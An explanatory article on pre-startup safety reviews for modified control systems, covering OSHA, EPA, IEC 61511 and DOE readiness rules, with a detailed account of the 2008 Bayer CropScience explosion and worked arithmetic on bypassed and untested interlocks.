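# Pre-startup safety reviews for automated control systems and AI agents

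## What a pre-startup safety review checks

A pre-startup safety review (PSSR) is a documented check a company makes before starting up a new or changed system. Reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, that the written procedures match the current equipment, that someone has analyzed the hazards, and that the operators have finished their training. Companies use these reviews in industries where a bad startup can kill people, mainly chemicals, oil refining and nuclear work. American chemical plants have been legally required to do them since 1992.

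During a shutdown for modification, contractors open pipes, technicians disconnect instruments, and engineers rewrite control logic and switch off alarms so that the work can go ahead. Each of them may have done the job well and checked it, but the PSSR looks at all of the work together. It takes place before dangerous material is put back into the process, when a decision not to start up would only cause a delay.

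An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps toward a goal set by a person. When its developer connects it to a browser or database for the first time, or puts it back into service after an incident, someone likewise has to decide whether it is ready. Chemical plants have had rules for this decision for more than thirty years, but lawmakers have only begun to write them for AI agents.

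### Where the review comes in the sequence

The PSSR comes near the end of a longer procedure called management of change. Before work on a proposed change begins, the plant describes the change, assesses its hazards, approves it and tells the people affected.

Suppose the level gauge on a storage tank has worn out, and an engineer wants to replace it with one that has a longer measuring range. She writes a change request that explains what will change and why. A small group then looks for what could go wrong. For instance, the control system could misread the new gauge and let the tank overfill. An authorized manager approves the change, perhaps on the condition that someone retests the high-level alarm. Technicians install the gauge and test it. Before the plant starts up, reviewers carry out the PSSR. They walk out to the tank with the drawings, read the test records and the revised procedure,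 and check that the manager's condition has been met.

None of this would have been necessary if the engineer had ordered an identical gauge. US law exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The exemption therefore depends on how much the specification records. If it gives only the gauge's pressure rating and connection size, a gauge with a different range satisfies it, and a real change is treated as routine maintenance. The problem is worse with software, because a new version usually keeps the old product name.

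### The four confirmations in US law

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates process safety through the rule 29 CFR 1910.119. It applies to plants that hold listed chemicals above set quantities and, with some exceptions, to those with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. Paragraph (i) deals with the PSSR. As it stood on August 13, 2026, in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online edition of the rule, the employer must confirm the following before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process:

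1. Construction and equipment agree with the design specifications.
2. Safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate.
3. For a new facility, the employer has carried out a process hazard analysis and has resolved or implemented its recommendations. For a modified facility, the employer has met the requirements for management of change.
4. Every employee involved in operating the process has completed training.

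For a modified plant, most of what the review checks comes from the management of change requirements. Before any change, the employer's procedures must address its technical basis, its impact on safety and health, the changes needed to operating procedures, the time it needs, and who must authorise it. Before startup, the employer must also inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contract workers whose tasks the change affects, a wider group than the operators named in paragraph (i).

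The hazard analysis for a modification, however, can be much less thorough than for a new plant. The analysis for a new plant needs a recognised method and a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including at least one member who knows the specific process. One such method is the hazard and operability study, in which the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature deviated from its intended value. For a modification, OSHA requires only that the procedures address the "impact of change on safety and health" and does not specify a method.

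A modification requires a PSSR only when it "is significant enough to require a change in the process safety information". Process safety information is the plant's written record of its chemicals, technology, equipment and safe limits. eCFR requires it to include toxicity and reactivity data, process chemistry, maximum inventory, upper and lower limits for such things as temperature and pressure, piping and instrument diagrams, the design of relief systems, and safety systems such as interlocks (automatic functions that block an action, or stop the process, unless set conditions are met). If a modification does not require a change to that record, the employer still has to manage the modification but can start up without a PSSR.

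This trigger fits control systems badly because the list does not include control software, operator screens or alarm settings. New interlock logic clearly changes the record. Redrawn screens, or a software version that leaves every interlock unchanged, may not change it, and careful engineers could disagree about whether they do. Yet a redrawn screen can mislead an operator as badly as a faulty gauge can.

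A plant that stops and restarts without changing anything does not need a pre-startup safety review (PSSR), although OSHA requires written procedures for startup after a turnaround (a long planned maintenance shutdown) and after an emergency shutdown. A plant that stops after a near miss does not need a PSSR either, unless its investigation leads to a modification.

Paragraph (i) also does not specify who should do the review. It does not require a team, particular qualifications, independence from the project or even a written record, although a company without a record would struggle to prove that it had confirmed anything. In practice companies use checklists of varying quality. According to SAFTENG's *What am I saying when I sign-off on the first line*, most PSSR forms just repeat the four lines of the rule, which may work when the person who signs knows thoroughly what each line entails.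 That is one safety website's impression, not a count, but such forms have a clear weakness, because a tick beside "equipment is in accordance with design specifications" could mean two days of testing or a glance at a drawing.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.77, for accidents that could affect the public off-site. Its wording is almost identical to OSHA's, but it uses "stationary source" instead of "facility" and "regulated substances" instead of "highly hazardous chemicals". According to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, EPA based its 1996 requirements for "Program 3", the strictest of its three tiers, on OSHA's standard. The tier below does not require a PSSR, but the operator must update procedures if necessary and train staff in them before restarting after a major change.

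Neither agency has altered its PSSR paragraph in 2026, as far as the published texts show. In the eCFR text of EPA's rule as of June 2026, several neighbouring sections carry notes of amendments made in 2017, 2019 and 2024, but the sections on management of change and pre-startup review carry none, so their wording dates from 1996. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published in February, proposes to undo parts of the agency's 2024 amendments, including provisions on analyses of safer technology. It would also revise the provision on process safety information. A change in that information triggers a PSSR, so editing its definition could change when a review is required without any amendment to section 68.77. The comment period has closed, and the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in August, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026),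 that it expected a final rule before the end of the year.

OSHA's own revision of its process safety rule looks further off. The agency moved the revision to its list of long-term actions in September 2025, as J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reported, and Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* still listed it there. OSHA expects to take no new regulatory step within twelve months on any item on that list.

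### What the checks mean for a control system

An inspector can compare a pressure vessel with its drawing by eye, but checking that a control system is "in accordance with design specifications" takes a programme of tests, because little of its behaviour is visible until someone operates it. In a large plant, the system tested is usually a distributed control system (DCS), the computer system operators use to monitor and run the process.

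Testing begins before the system reaches the plant. In a factory acceptance test, engineers from the buyer and the vendor set up the cabinets and screens at the vendor's works, feed in simulated signals and go through the specification line by line, checking, for example, that an alarm sounds at a set value or that a valve closes when two conditions hold. Faults are cheap to fix there because the programmers are nearby and no production is waiting. But the factory lacks the plant's pipes, field wiring and neighbouring systems, so a site acceptance test repeats the essential parts after installation, on the plant's own power supply and network.

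The next step is the loop check, in which technicians working in pairs by radio trace every signal from the sensor to the screen and from the screen to the valve. One technician applies a known pressure or current at the instrument, while the other checks that the console shows the right number under the right label in the right unit. The technician at the console then orders the valve to open halfway and then fully, and the one in the field checks that the correct valve moves in the right direction. A big plant has thousands of these loops. Checking them is slow and dull, but it finds crossed wires, wrong labels and valves that move backwards.

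Calibration means adjusting an instrument so that its reading matches the true value. Operators can still see a wrong value when the instrument is correctly calibrated, so a calibration certificate does not prove that the screen is right. In the earlier tank example, suppose the old gauge measured from 0 to 8 metres and the new one measures from 0 to 10. Both send a current of 4 milliamps for an empty tank and 20 milliamps at the top of their range. The technician calibrates the new gauge correctly, but nobody changes the scale in the DCS. With 8 metres of liquid in the tank, the gauge sends 16.8 milliamps, which the DCS displays as 6.4 metres because it still uses the old scale. An alarm set at 7 metres will sound at a true level of 8.75 metres. If the tank overflows at 8.5 metres, it will do so before the alarm sounds.

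The gauge would pass a test on its own, and so would the alarm if the tester typed a level of 7 metres into the console and heard it sound. The fault lies between these two working parts, so only a test of the whole path from the liquid to the screen would find it.

Interlocks also need end-to-end testing. Technicians create the dangerous condition, or simulate it as close to the sensor as they safely can, and check whether the pump stops or the valve shuts. They also try the forbidden action, such as opening a feed valve before the vessel is warm enough, to confirm that the system blocks it. Finally, they check whether the interlock resets itself after it trips, because that can restart a pump while someone is still working out why it stopped.

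A bypass is the deliberate disabling of an interlock or alarm. Technicians often have to bypass one interlock to test another, and they may also need a bypass for startup itself. For example, a trip that stops a pump on low flow would stop it at every startup, in the seconds before flow has built up. Because a bypass may be left in place after it is no longer needed, the plant keeps a list of active bypasses that records who authorised each one, what protection replaces the disabled one, and when the bypass ends. The reviewers in a PSSR should compare this list with the actual state of the control system, since a bypass that hurts people is likely to be an unrecorded one. They then have each bypass removed or knowingly accept it.

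OSHA's rule can permit such acceptance. It requires employers to inspect and test sensors, alarms and interlocks, and to record the date, the tester's name, the equipment's serial number, the test and the result. They must correct deficiencies before further use or "in a safe and timely manner when necessary means are taken ...". The rule doesn't name factory tests, site tests or loop checks, but its general requirement to follow good engineering practice covers them.

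All of this work falls in the last weeks of a project, when earlier delays have already shortened the time available. *Perform a Proper Pre-Startup Safety Review*, from the trade magazine Chemical Processing, says that limited time and tight budgets often tempt people to rush the PSSR or skip it entirely. In 2008, Bayer CropScience started a pesticide unit in West Virginia before it had finished checking a new control system, and the explosion that followed killed two workers.

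### The functional safety assessment under IEC 61511

Industry has a stricter check for one part of the control system, the safety instrumented system. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that many plants have alongside the DCS, and its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when it leaves its limits. The international standard IEC 61511 governs the system from the first hazard study to removal. It requires a functional safety assessment, which is an independent judgement that the automatic safety functions are fit for use.

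IEC 61511 describes five stages at which to make such an assessment: after the hazard study and the writing of the safety requirements, after design, after installation and validation, after some experience of operation, and after a modification. The assessment after installation is the one that no project may leave out, because it has to come before the hazards are present. At that stage the assessors must confirm that:

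- the company has carried out the hazard and risk assessment and has implemented or resolved the recommendations that concern the safety system;
- procedures for design changes during the project exist, and the project team has followed them;
- the company has resolved the recommendations of earlier functional safety assessments;
- the system's design, construction and installation match the safety requirements, and someone has identified and resolved every difference;
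- safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures for the system are in place;
- validation, the full test of the installed system against its requirements, was properly planned and is complete;
- employees have had their training, and operators and maintenance staff have the information they need;
- plans exist for further assessments.

OSHA's four confirmations are all recognisable in this list. The standard mostly adds follow-up. The system may differ from its requirements only if someone has identified the difference and dealt with it, and the recommendations from the last assessment must be closed before the current assessment can be.

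A plant that modifies a safety instrumented system must repeat the procedure. It first analyses how the proposed change would affect safety. The assessors consider that analysis and confirm that the work complies with the standard. Under the 2016 edition, the plant needs both an assessment and an authorisation before it begins the modification. The assessors therefore review the change early, when their findings can still alter the design, as well as at the end.

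IEC 61511 requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person who did not take part in the project's design work. For assessments during operation, that person must not be involved in running or maintaining the system. He or she may work for the same company. IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, requires more independence as the stakes rise, from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation.

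The assessment covers only the safety instrumented system, though, not the ordinary controls. If a company replaces its whole DCS but leaves the separate safety system alone, IEC 61511 may require little of it, even though every operator in the control room now works with unfamiliar screens. Reviewing that change therefore falls to the PSSR.

### Readiness reviews for nuclear restarts

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites that contractors run. Its version of the PSSR is the readiness review. The current rules are in DOE Order 425.1F, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2*, which the department approved on August 5, 2026. It replaced 425.1E, which had replaced the long-standing 425.1D in 2024.

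OSHA considers only whether a facility was modified, while DOE also considers why it stopped and for how long. DOE requires a contractor to have a readiness review after a major modification. It also requires one after a shutdown of 24 months, or after any shutdown that a DOE management official ordered for safety reasons, even if nothing has changed since. Routine restarts are exempt only if the interruption was short and the contractor restarts under approved procedures that give specific direction for normal conditions.

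The order sets out fourteen core requirements, two of which concern only DOE's own staff. Several resemble the checks in a PSSR, in more detail. Procedures must reflect every modification to the facility's systems, and only the latest revision of each procedure may be in use. Reviewers examine records of tests and calibration. Any open maintenance jobs must have a written evaluation of whether leaving them undone could harm operations. Training must cover all aspects of the modifications, and reviewers judge what people know from examination results, interviews and watching them work. Where applicable, the contractor also needs a startup plan that includes graded operation and further testing after the restart.

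Reviewers classify each finding as pre-start or post-start. A pre-start finding is a deficiency that would make operations unsafe, so the contractor must correct it before the restart. A post-start finding is a longer-term problem, and the facility may restart before it is fixed if there is an approved corrective plan. Having two classes is useful because a review that can only pass or fail puts pressure on its members to overlook small problems. Team members who disagree with the conclusion can include a minority opinion in the final report. A DOE review normally takes three weeks, with one week each for reviewing documents, working on site and writing the report.

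Who approves a restart depends on the reason for it. After a safety shutdown ordered by DOE, a DOE official decides. After a major modification, a senior contractor official decides, and the contractor's own team does the review under a plan that DOE has agreed to. Team members may not assess work they are directly responsible for, but the company that made the change still judges it and approves the restart.

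The 2026 order is less demanding than its predecessor. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) also covered Hazard Category 3 facilities, where an accident would have only local effects, and the 2026 order drops them. Under the 2024 order, DOE conducted a review in addition to the contractor's own or in parallel with it. Now either DOE or the contractor conducts the review. The 2024 order barred every member of a DOE team from assessing facilities for which they had direct responsibility. The 2026 order keeps that bar for the team leader but applies it to the other members only "to the maximum extent possible". DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy had already issued its own order, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2025), which has the same title as the 2026 order and replaced the general order for the facilities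 it covered.

The new order appeared in the same month that DOE released the first results of a wider effort to cut paperwork, with about 58 directives revised or cancelled. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) describes the aim as greater efficiency without loss of safety. That may prove right for the small facilities. The loss of the second review is harder to dismiss, because a second team could catch what the first had missed.

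### How dangerous are startups and changes?

People in the process industries take it for granted that plant startups are dangerous. Temperatures and pressures pass through ranges the plant never otherwise reaches, operators do work by hand that is normally automated, some interlocks are bypassed, and a crew may go years between startups. The statistics behind this belief are older and less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests.

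The most familiar estimate of startup risk comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, which says that incidents occur five times as often during startup as during normal operation. The estimate is based on loss data from 1992. Loss data record costly accidents, so they mostly leave out leaks and near misses, and the plants used instruments and control systems from the 1980s and earlier. In 1996 Amoco, an American oil company that merged with BP in 1998, put the factor at ten, but this is an internal figure that outsiders cannot check.

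In oil refining, according to a 2010 figure, 50 percent of process safety incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent operations. This is a share, not a rate, and it covers more than startups, so it can't be compared directly with the other two figures. It can be converted to a relative hourly rate by assuming how much time refineries spend in such operations. If they take up a tenth of all hours, the incident rate would be nine times the ordinary one, close to Amoco's factor. If they take up a fifth, it would be four times the ordinary one, a little below the fivefold figure. The three figures are therefore compatible, and together they make it unlikely that startup is as safe as ordinary running. They are not precise enough to show whether the factor today is four or ten, and none of them distinguishes startups after a modification from startups where nothing has changed.

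In *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classified 34 incidents involving control systems by the stage of the system's life at which the main cause arose. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20 percent of the incidents, operation and maintenance for 15 percent, design and implementation for another 15 percent, and installation and commissioning for 6 percent.

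Twenty percent of the 34 cases is only seven incidents, so a difference of two or three would have changed the figure considerably. HSE did not choose the cases at random, and they predate most of the software in a modern control room. They show that changes to running systems cause a noticeable share of incidents, but they can't be used to estimate the risk of any single change because nobody counted the changes that went well.

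Inadequate specification accounted for the largest share of incidents in HSE's sample, fifteen incidents or 44 percent. In these cases the system did what its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong or incomplete. A reviewer who checks only that a control system matches its specification will approve a system with this kind of error. Only the hazard analysis can catch it, which is a good reason to read the analysis during a PSSR instead of merely confirming that it exists.

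## The untested control system at Bayer CropScience (2008)

A hazard analysis depends on assumptions about how people run the plant. At Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, the analysts assumed that the interlocks on a dangerous vessel would be active at every startup, but some operators habitually bypassed them. The vessel exploded on August 28, 2008, during the first restart after Bayer installed a new control system. Two workers died, and eight other people needed treatment for possible chemical exposure. The county's emergency director advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors, and the advice stood for about three hours.

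The main account of the accident is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but can't issue fines. Its investigators interviewed staff, examined the wreckage and read the control system's data, so they could compare what the operators believed that day with what was happening in the vessel.

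### What the residue treater did

Bayer made methomyl, an insecticide, in a solvent called methyl isobutyl ketone (MIBK). Operators then added hexane to make the methomyl crystallize. Centrifuges separated out the crystals, and a distillation unit called the flasher recovered most of the solvent for reuse. The waste left at the bottom of the flasher normally contained up to about 22 percent methomyl by weight. Bayer burned this waste in the plant's boilers, but first had to reduce the methomyl to about 0.5 percent in the residue treater.

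The treater was a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel in which heat alone broke the methomyl down. The reaction gives off heat and gas, and it speeds up as the temperature and concentration rise, so its own heat can make it run away. The designers controlled it by never letting much methomyl collect in the vessel. Operators were to fill the treater to about 30 percent with clean solvent, circulate the solvent through a heating loop until it reached about 135 °C, and only then let in the waste. The solvent diluted the waste and absorbed the heat of the reaction, and at 135 °C the methomyl broke down soon after it arrived.

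If operators feed the waste into a cold vessel, the methomyl collects without breaking down, and all of it can react at once when the vessel later warms up. According to the written procedure, heating the tank with more than 1.3 percent methomyl in it could cause a runaway reaction. The relief system, which vents excess pressure, could not have saved the vessel. Its designers had sized it for a maximum of 1 or 2 percent methomyl (the Board gives both figures) and had concluded that no relief system could protect the vessel above the design limit.

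Three interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was ready:

- The temperature interlock blocked the feed until the contents were hot enough.
- The pressure interlock blocked it while the pressure was too high.
- The flow interlock blocked it until solvent was circulating through the loop.

Bayer classed the temperature and pressure interlocks as safety interlocks, so bypassing them required a password that the operators were not supposed to have. It classed the flow interlock as an "operating" interlock. None of the three measured the concentration of methomyl in the waste. The procedure did not require anyone to analyse the waste on its way to the treater, and the pipe had no sampling point.

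The original design set the minimum temperature at 85 °C, but too little methomyl broke down at that temperature, so engineers raised the minimum to 135 °C and added the heater. According to several operators, the heater could reach only about 130 °C. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees short, opened the feed valve by hand, and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. This did no harm when the vessel was full of hot solvent, so it became a habit.

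The team that analysed the unit's hazards in 2005 missed this habit. It covered 37 sections of the process in 12 days of about six hours each, or roughly two hours a section. It assumed that the temperature interlock would work and that operators followed the written steps, and it treated excess methomyl downstream of the crystallizers as a product quality problem. The team noted that operators could get into the old control system and change its program and alarm settings, but it recommended nothing to stop them. After an explosion killed a worker in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had already asked for better rules on bypassing interlocks during startup.

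### A new screen for an old process

Operators ran the methomyl unit and the neighbouring Larvin unit, which turned methomyl into another insecticide, from separate stations in one control room. Bayer moved the Larvin unit to a Siemens DCS in 2007 and replaced the methomyl unit's Honeywell system with a Siemens DCS during a long shutdown in 2008.

The Honeywell display was laid out like a spreadsheet, with a line for each item. Operators typed commands on a keyboard and could change several variables at once. On the Siemens display, they saw a picture of the process, clicked on a device with a mouse, and changed one variable at a time. The Board judged that this made data entry clearer but much slower. Operators also complained that the system responded slowly to commands. To start a reaction or trace an alarm, they had to move between several screens, and some equipment took up at least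 three of the five screens available for watching the process. They had asked the Siemens engineers for overview screens showing several pieces of equipment together, but these were not ready for the August startup.

The units of measurement had also changed. The old system showed the level in a vessel as "percent full", while the new one showed a total quantity, which the Board gives as pounds in one place and gallons in another. For the residue treater, an operator used to looking for 30 percent would now have to look for 1,350 gallons, or roughly 9,000 pounds of solvent. Operators attached paper conversion sheets to the console, but some sheets had not been made by the day of the accident. The ratio between the solvents MIBK and hexane determines whether the methomyl crystallizes. One operator told investigators that this ratio also appeared as a different number, and that at the start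 "we were pretty much guessing".

Bayer had prepared the Larvin operators for the same change with some care. They attended four formal training sessions, taught by a Bayer process engineer and a contractor from the company that had configured the system. They practised on a simulator and had help at hand during the startup. The training manual did not match the steps an operator would take, but the operators were proficient on the system by spring 2008.

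Management decided that the methomyl unit's operators did not need comprehensive formal training. It assumed that skill gained on the Larvin unit would carry over, and that operators who had helped design the new screens already knew them well enough. It offered the methomyl operators optional practice time at the console and let each of them decide how much was enough.

The assumption was partly right, because an operator who has used a system for a year knows its menus, alarms and mouse. But that operator has not learned which numbers are normal for a different process, or which screens to open when it goes wrong. Methomyl was also much harder to control than Larvin. Voluntary practice is a weak remedy because operators can't easily judge how ready they are for faults they have never seen on the new screens. The Board thought that with full training the operators might have recognised the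 trouble with the solvents much sooner. Its *Safety Digest* on startups and shutdowns recommends that companies consider using simulators to train operators for abnormal situations.

### The checks that failed

Bayer could not truthfully have given any of the four confirmations that US law requires before a startup. It did carry out separate PSSRs for the new control system and the residue treater, a new vessel that replaced a corroded one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the new vessel played no part in the accident. The problem was that staff had not tested or finished everything around it.

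The procedure required a solvent-only run before any methomyl entered the treater. The run would have cleaned the vessel and piping, checked the instruments' calibration, taken the new control system through its operating sequences, and left the treater filled and heated as the startup required. Staff flushed the other equipment but skipped the run on the treater, and they could not tell investigators who had decided to go ahead without it. Operators said that restricted solvent flow upstream had kept them from finishing the calibration, which was a reason to delay the startup.

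Engineers had not verified that all the new system's controls and instruments worked, so operators were still tuning and calibrating it while they made methomyl. A faulty relay shut down the two centrifuges whenever both ran together. After the explosion, investigators found that a manual valve on the steam supply to the treater's heater was closed when it should have been fully open, but the computer data showed steam flowing to the heater. The Board attributed the false reading to bad calibration, a faulty flow instrument or a misaligned vent valve. Checking valve positions in the field would have revealed the closed valve, and so would the solvent run, because the solvent would not have warmed up.

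Two valve problems some distance from the treater helped to overload it. A small line fed drops of MIBK to the instruments to keep solids from building up in them. During the shutdown someone left a valve out of this line, and solvent ran continuously into the process until staff found the gap the day before the explosion. On a condenser upstream, the stem of a cooling water valve had broken with the valve closed, so MIBK vapour that should have condensed there carried on through the process. Both faults raised the ratio of MIBK to hexane in the crystallizers, so methomyl stayed dissolved, passed through the centrifuge and ended up in the waste going to the treater.

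Operators worked from an unsigned draft procedure dated November 2007, which did not explain how to run the unit with the Siemens system. Only about 400 of its more than 1,000 pages contained instructions for running the unit. Many operators told investigators that they did not rely on the draft because they knew how to run the unit without it. Reading the section on the treater would still have helped them, because the draft, like the approved version before it, required the solvent run.

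The review of the residue treater was an eight-page checklist with boxes for "yes", "no" and "not applicable". The reviewers answered "yes" to a question about whether adequate operating procedures existed for the change. In the review of the control system, they marked equipment checks as complete when they were not, much as people at BP's Texas City refinery had signed off checks that nobody had done. They also correctly recorded that nobody had arranged enough technical support for the startup, and named two people to deal with it, but set no due date.

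The reviewers answered the item on technical support honestly and found a real gap, but the form let the startup go ahead with the gap still open. The technical adviser assigned to the methomyl unit had never worked on it before this project. In the days before the accident he had worked as many as 15 to 17 hours a day. He had gone home by the evening of August 28, and no technical adviser was on duty at night.

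Staff told investigators that neither operators nor other specialists had taken a direct part in the limited review work. This excluded the people who knew that the heater was inadequate and that colleagues bypassed the temperature interlock. The reviewers also missed a bypass that a contractor had put on the flow interlock during the changeover and never removed. The residue treater checklist did not include a check that the unit's air monitor for methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic ingredient of methomyl, was working. The monitor had malfunctioned in May and stopped recording two weeks before the explosion. On the night of the explosion, Bayer's emergency staff believed the monitor was working and took the absence of an alarm to mean that no MIC had escaped or that the fire was consuming it.

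Management had set no deadline for the restart, but stocks of methomyl were running low and demand for Larvin was high. Bayer had also replaced the first-line supervisors in each unit with self-directed teams. According to the Board, the operating team decided to start the unit, so the people who most wanted to end a long and tiring shutdown also judged whether the plant was ready.

### From the first feed to the explosion

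The startup began on Monday, August 25. By the middle of the week the reactor was making methomyl, but operators found no crystals when they opened the centrifuge. This could mean that the reactor was producing no methomyl, so none could collect in the treater, or that the methomyl was staying dissolved and going into the waste. Laboratory results already showed that it was going into the waste. Four samples of the liquid entering the flasher, taken over two days, contained far more methomyl than they should have, with the highest at 4.0 percent, eight times the limit. The startup team, busy with other faults, did not act on the results and concluded that the reactor was making no methomyl. Meanwhile, the flasher removed solvent and concentrated the waste to as much as 40 percent methomyl, nearly twice the normal level.

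At about 4 a.m. on Thursday, August 28, the board operator, who ran the unit from the console, manually opened the treater's feed valve. The treater was cold and nearly empty. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and the contractor's bypass of the flow interlock was still in place. The pressure interlock offered no protection against this mistake because cold waste does not raise the pressure much until it starts to react.

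The waste ran into the treater at about 1.5 gallons a minute. At the 6 a.m. shift change, nobody mentioned that the treater was in use. The day shift's outside operator, who worked among the equipment, thought the treater was still out of service and did not take the morning sample. At the end of the day shift, another operator, distracted by a problem elsewhere, failed to pass on a laboratory result showing too much methomyl.

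At 6:14 p.m., after 14 hours of feeding, the outside operator started the circulation pump. The treater held about 1,300 gallons at 60 to 65 °C. Operators added MIBK at about 80 °C to raise the level towards 50 percent, and the board operator set the controls to heat the mixture. At 6:38 the temperature began to climb. The rise looked like that of a normal startup, so the board operator thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and it was adding no heat. The heat came from the methomyl and from methylthioacetaldoxime, an unreacted ingredient that breaks down at a lower temperature than methomyl. In training, Bayer had not taught operators that this ingredient could also set off a runaway reaction.

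The Board says the temperature rose about 0.6 degrees a minute but doesn't specify the scale. Later readings fit Fahrenheit, which would be about a third of a degree Celsius a minute, slow enough to be mistaken for ordinary heating. At 10:21 p.m., when the vessel was 51 percent full, the circulation flow suddenly dropped to zero. Less than three minutes later, the temperature had reached 141 °C and was rising by more than two degrees a minute towards the safe limit of 155 °C.

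The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25. The board operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault on the old vessel, and sent two outside operators to check it. He also switched the circulation system to full cooling. Staff realised afterwards that the new vent had not run long enough to clog. The treater burst at 10:33 as the two men approached it. One died at the scene and the other died 41 days later in a burn centre.

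The 5,700-pound vessel tore loose and flew into the production unit. A tank about 70 feet away, on the other side, could hold 6,700 gallons of MIC, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A steel shield protected the tank from the debris and the fire. The Board calculated that the vessel might have caused an MIC release if it had struck near the top of the shield's frame.

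### Did the control system cause the explosion?

The sudden loss of circulation at 10:21 looks like strong evidence against the new software. Bayer's own investigators traced it to an undocumented change to the temperature control during the upgrade. When the system switched from heating to cooling, it closed the valves to both the heater and the cooler, so the liquid could not circulate.

Both Bayer and the Board nevertheless concluded that this error did not cause the explosion, and their reasoning is sound. The cooler could handle an average concentration of about 0.5 percent methomyl. The treater held at least 40 percent, so the cooler could not have stopped the reaction even at full flow. The error still shows how little testing Bayer had done, because a solvent run that heated the treater to its set temperature would have triggered the same switch with nothing reactive inside.

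The untested controls helped cause the accident in other ways. The unfamiliar display and poorly calibrated instruments made it harder to correct the solvent ratio, and the series of faults kept staff from asking why the centrifuge was empty. But operators had started bypassing the temperature interlock under the old Honeywell system, because of a heater that nobody had fixed. Both problems would have remained even if the new Siemens system had been fully tested, so reviewing only the new software would not have been enough.

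How much managers knew about the bypassing is unclear. The Board wrote in its final report that they were too far removed from the process to know about it. But John Vorderbrueggen, the Board's investigations manager, said in the news release *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) that bypassing had happened before "with managers' knowledge". The Board also noted in the final report that supervisors commonly left their passwords logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems that gave trouble during startup, which means at least some people above the operators must have known.

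### The arithmetic of bypassed and untested interlocks

An example with invented numbers shows how much protection a bypass removes. Suppose that in 1 startup in 10 an operator tries to feed the vessel too early. Two interlocks should block the feed, and each fails 1 time in 10. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that when one fails, the other is no more likely to fail. The waste then reaches the cold vessel only if the operator makes the mistake and both interlocks fail:

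1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

The hazard gets through in 1 startup in 100 with one interlock bypassed, and in 1 in 10 with both bypassed, which is as often as the operator makes the mistake. A plant with ten startups a year would have one such event a century, on average, with both interlocks working, and one a year with both bypassed.

Real interlocks are rarely as independent as this. At Bayer they were part of the same control system, where a supervisor's open login could let anyone bypass them. Suppose, again with an invented number, that an open login leads someone to bypass both interlocks in 1 startup in 20, regardless of what else happens. The hazard now gets through in 1/10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 6 startups in 1,000, six times as many as before. Most of that risk comes from the login, so more reliable interlocks would reduce it only slightly.

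The calculation also assumes that bypasses are independent of the operator's mistake. At Bayer they were linked, because operators bypassed the temperature interlock in order to feed the treater early. If operators bypass both interlocks in only 1 startup in 10, but do so in every startup where they feed too early, the interlocks never stop an early feed. An auditor who found the interlocks active in 90 percent of startups would have learned almost nothing about the risk.

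An interlock can also stop working without anyone bypassing it. A sensor sticks or a valve seizes, and nobody notices, because the interlock has nothing to do until something goes wrong. Only a test reveals the fault. If such faults occur at a steady rate λ, and technicians test and repair the interlock at intervals of T, its average chance of failing when needed is roughly:

λ × T / 2

The chance is close to zero just after a successful test and grows to about λ × T just before the next one, so the average is about λ × T / 2. With an invented rate of one fault in ten years, yearly testing gives an average chance of 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5 percent, and testing every two years gives 10 percent. For testing every four years, the formula gives 20 percent, slightly above the exact figure of about 18 percent, because it works well only when λ × T is small.

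Longer intervals between tests increase the risk more when a plant relies on two interlocks. In the example above, two interlocks that each fail 5 percent of the time let the hazard through in 1 startup in 4,000. Doubling the interval raises each failure rate to 10 percent and quadruples the risk, to 1 startup in 1,000. If technicians always test both interlocks on the same day, the risk is about a third higher still, because both are least reliable at the same time.

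The formula assumes that the interlock passed an initial test. In a new control system that nobody has fully tested, a programmer may have entered the wrong limit or connected the wrong signal, so the interlock may never have worked. The contractor's bypass at Bayer had the same effect. The flow interlock was off before the first startup on the new system began, so it could not have blocked the feed, however reliable its parts were.

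### What the Board recommended

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put the neglected PSSR and the lack of testing and calibration first in its list of causes, but it did not ask Bayer to change how it did these reviews. The Board's twelve recommendations dealt with hazard analysis, procedures, control rooms, emergency response and government inspection.

The Board came closest to addressing bypassing when it recommended that Bayer's hazard analysts examine what would happen if someone deliberately disabled a safeguard. Bayer revised its policy by July 2011 but updated each analysis only when its five-yearly revision was due, so the work at its US plants took until 2016. The Board closed the recommendation as acceptable in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017).

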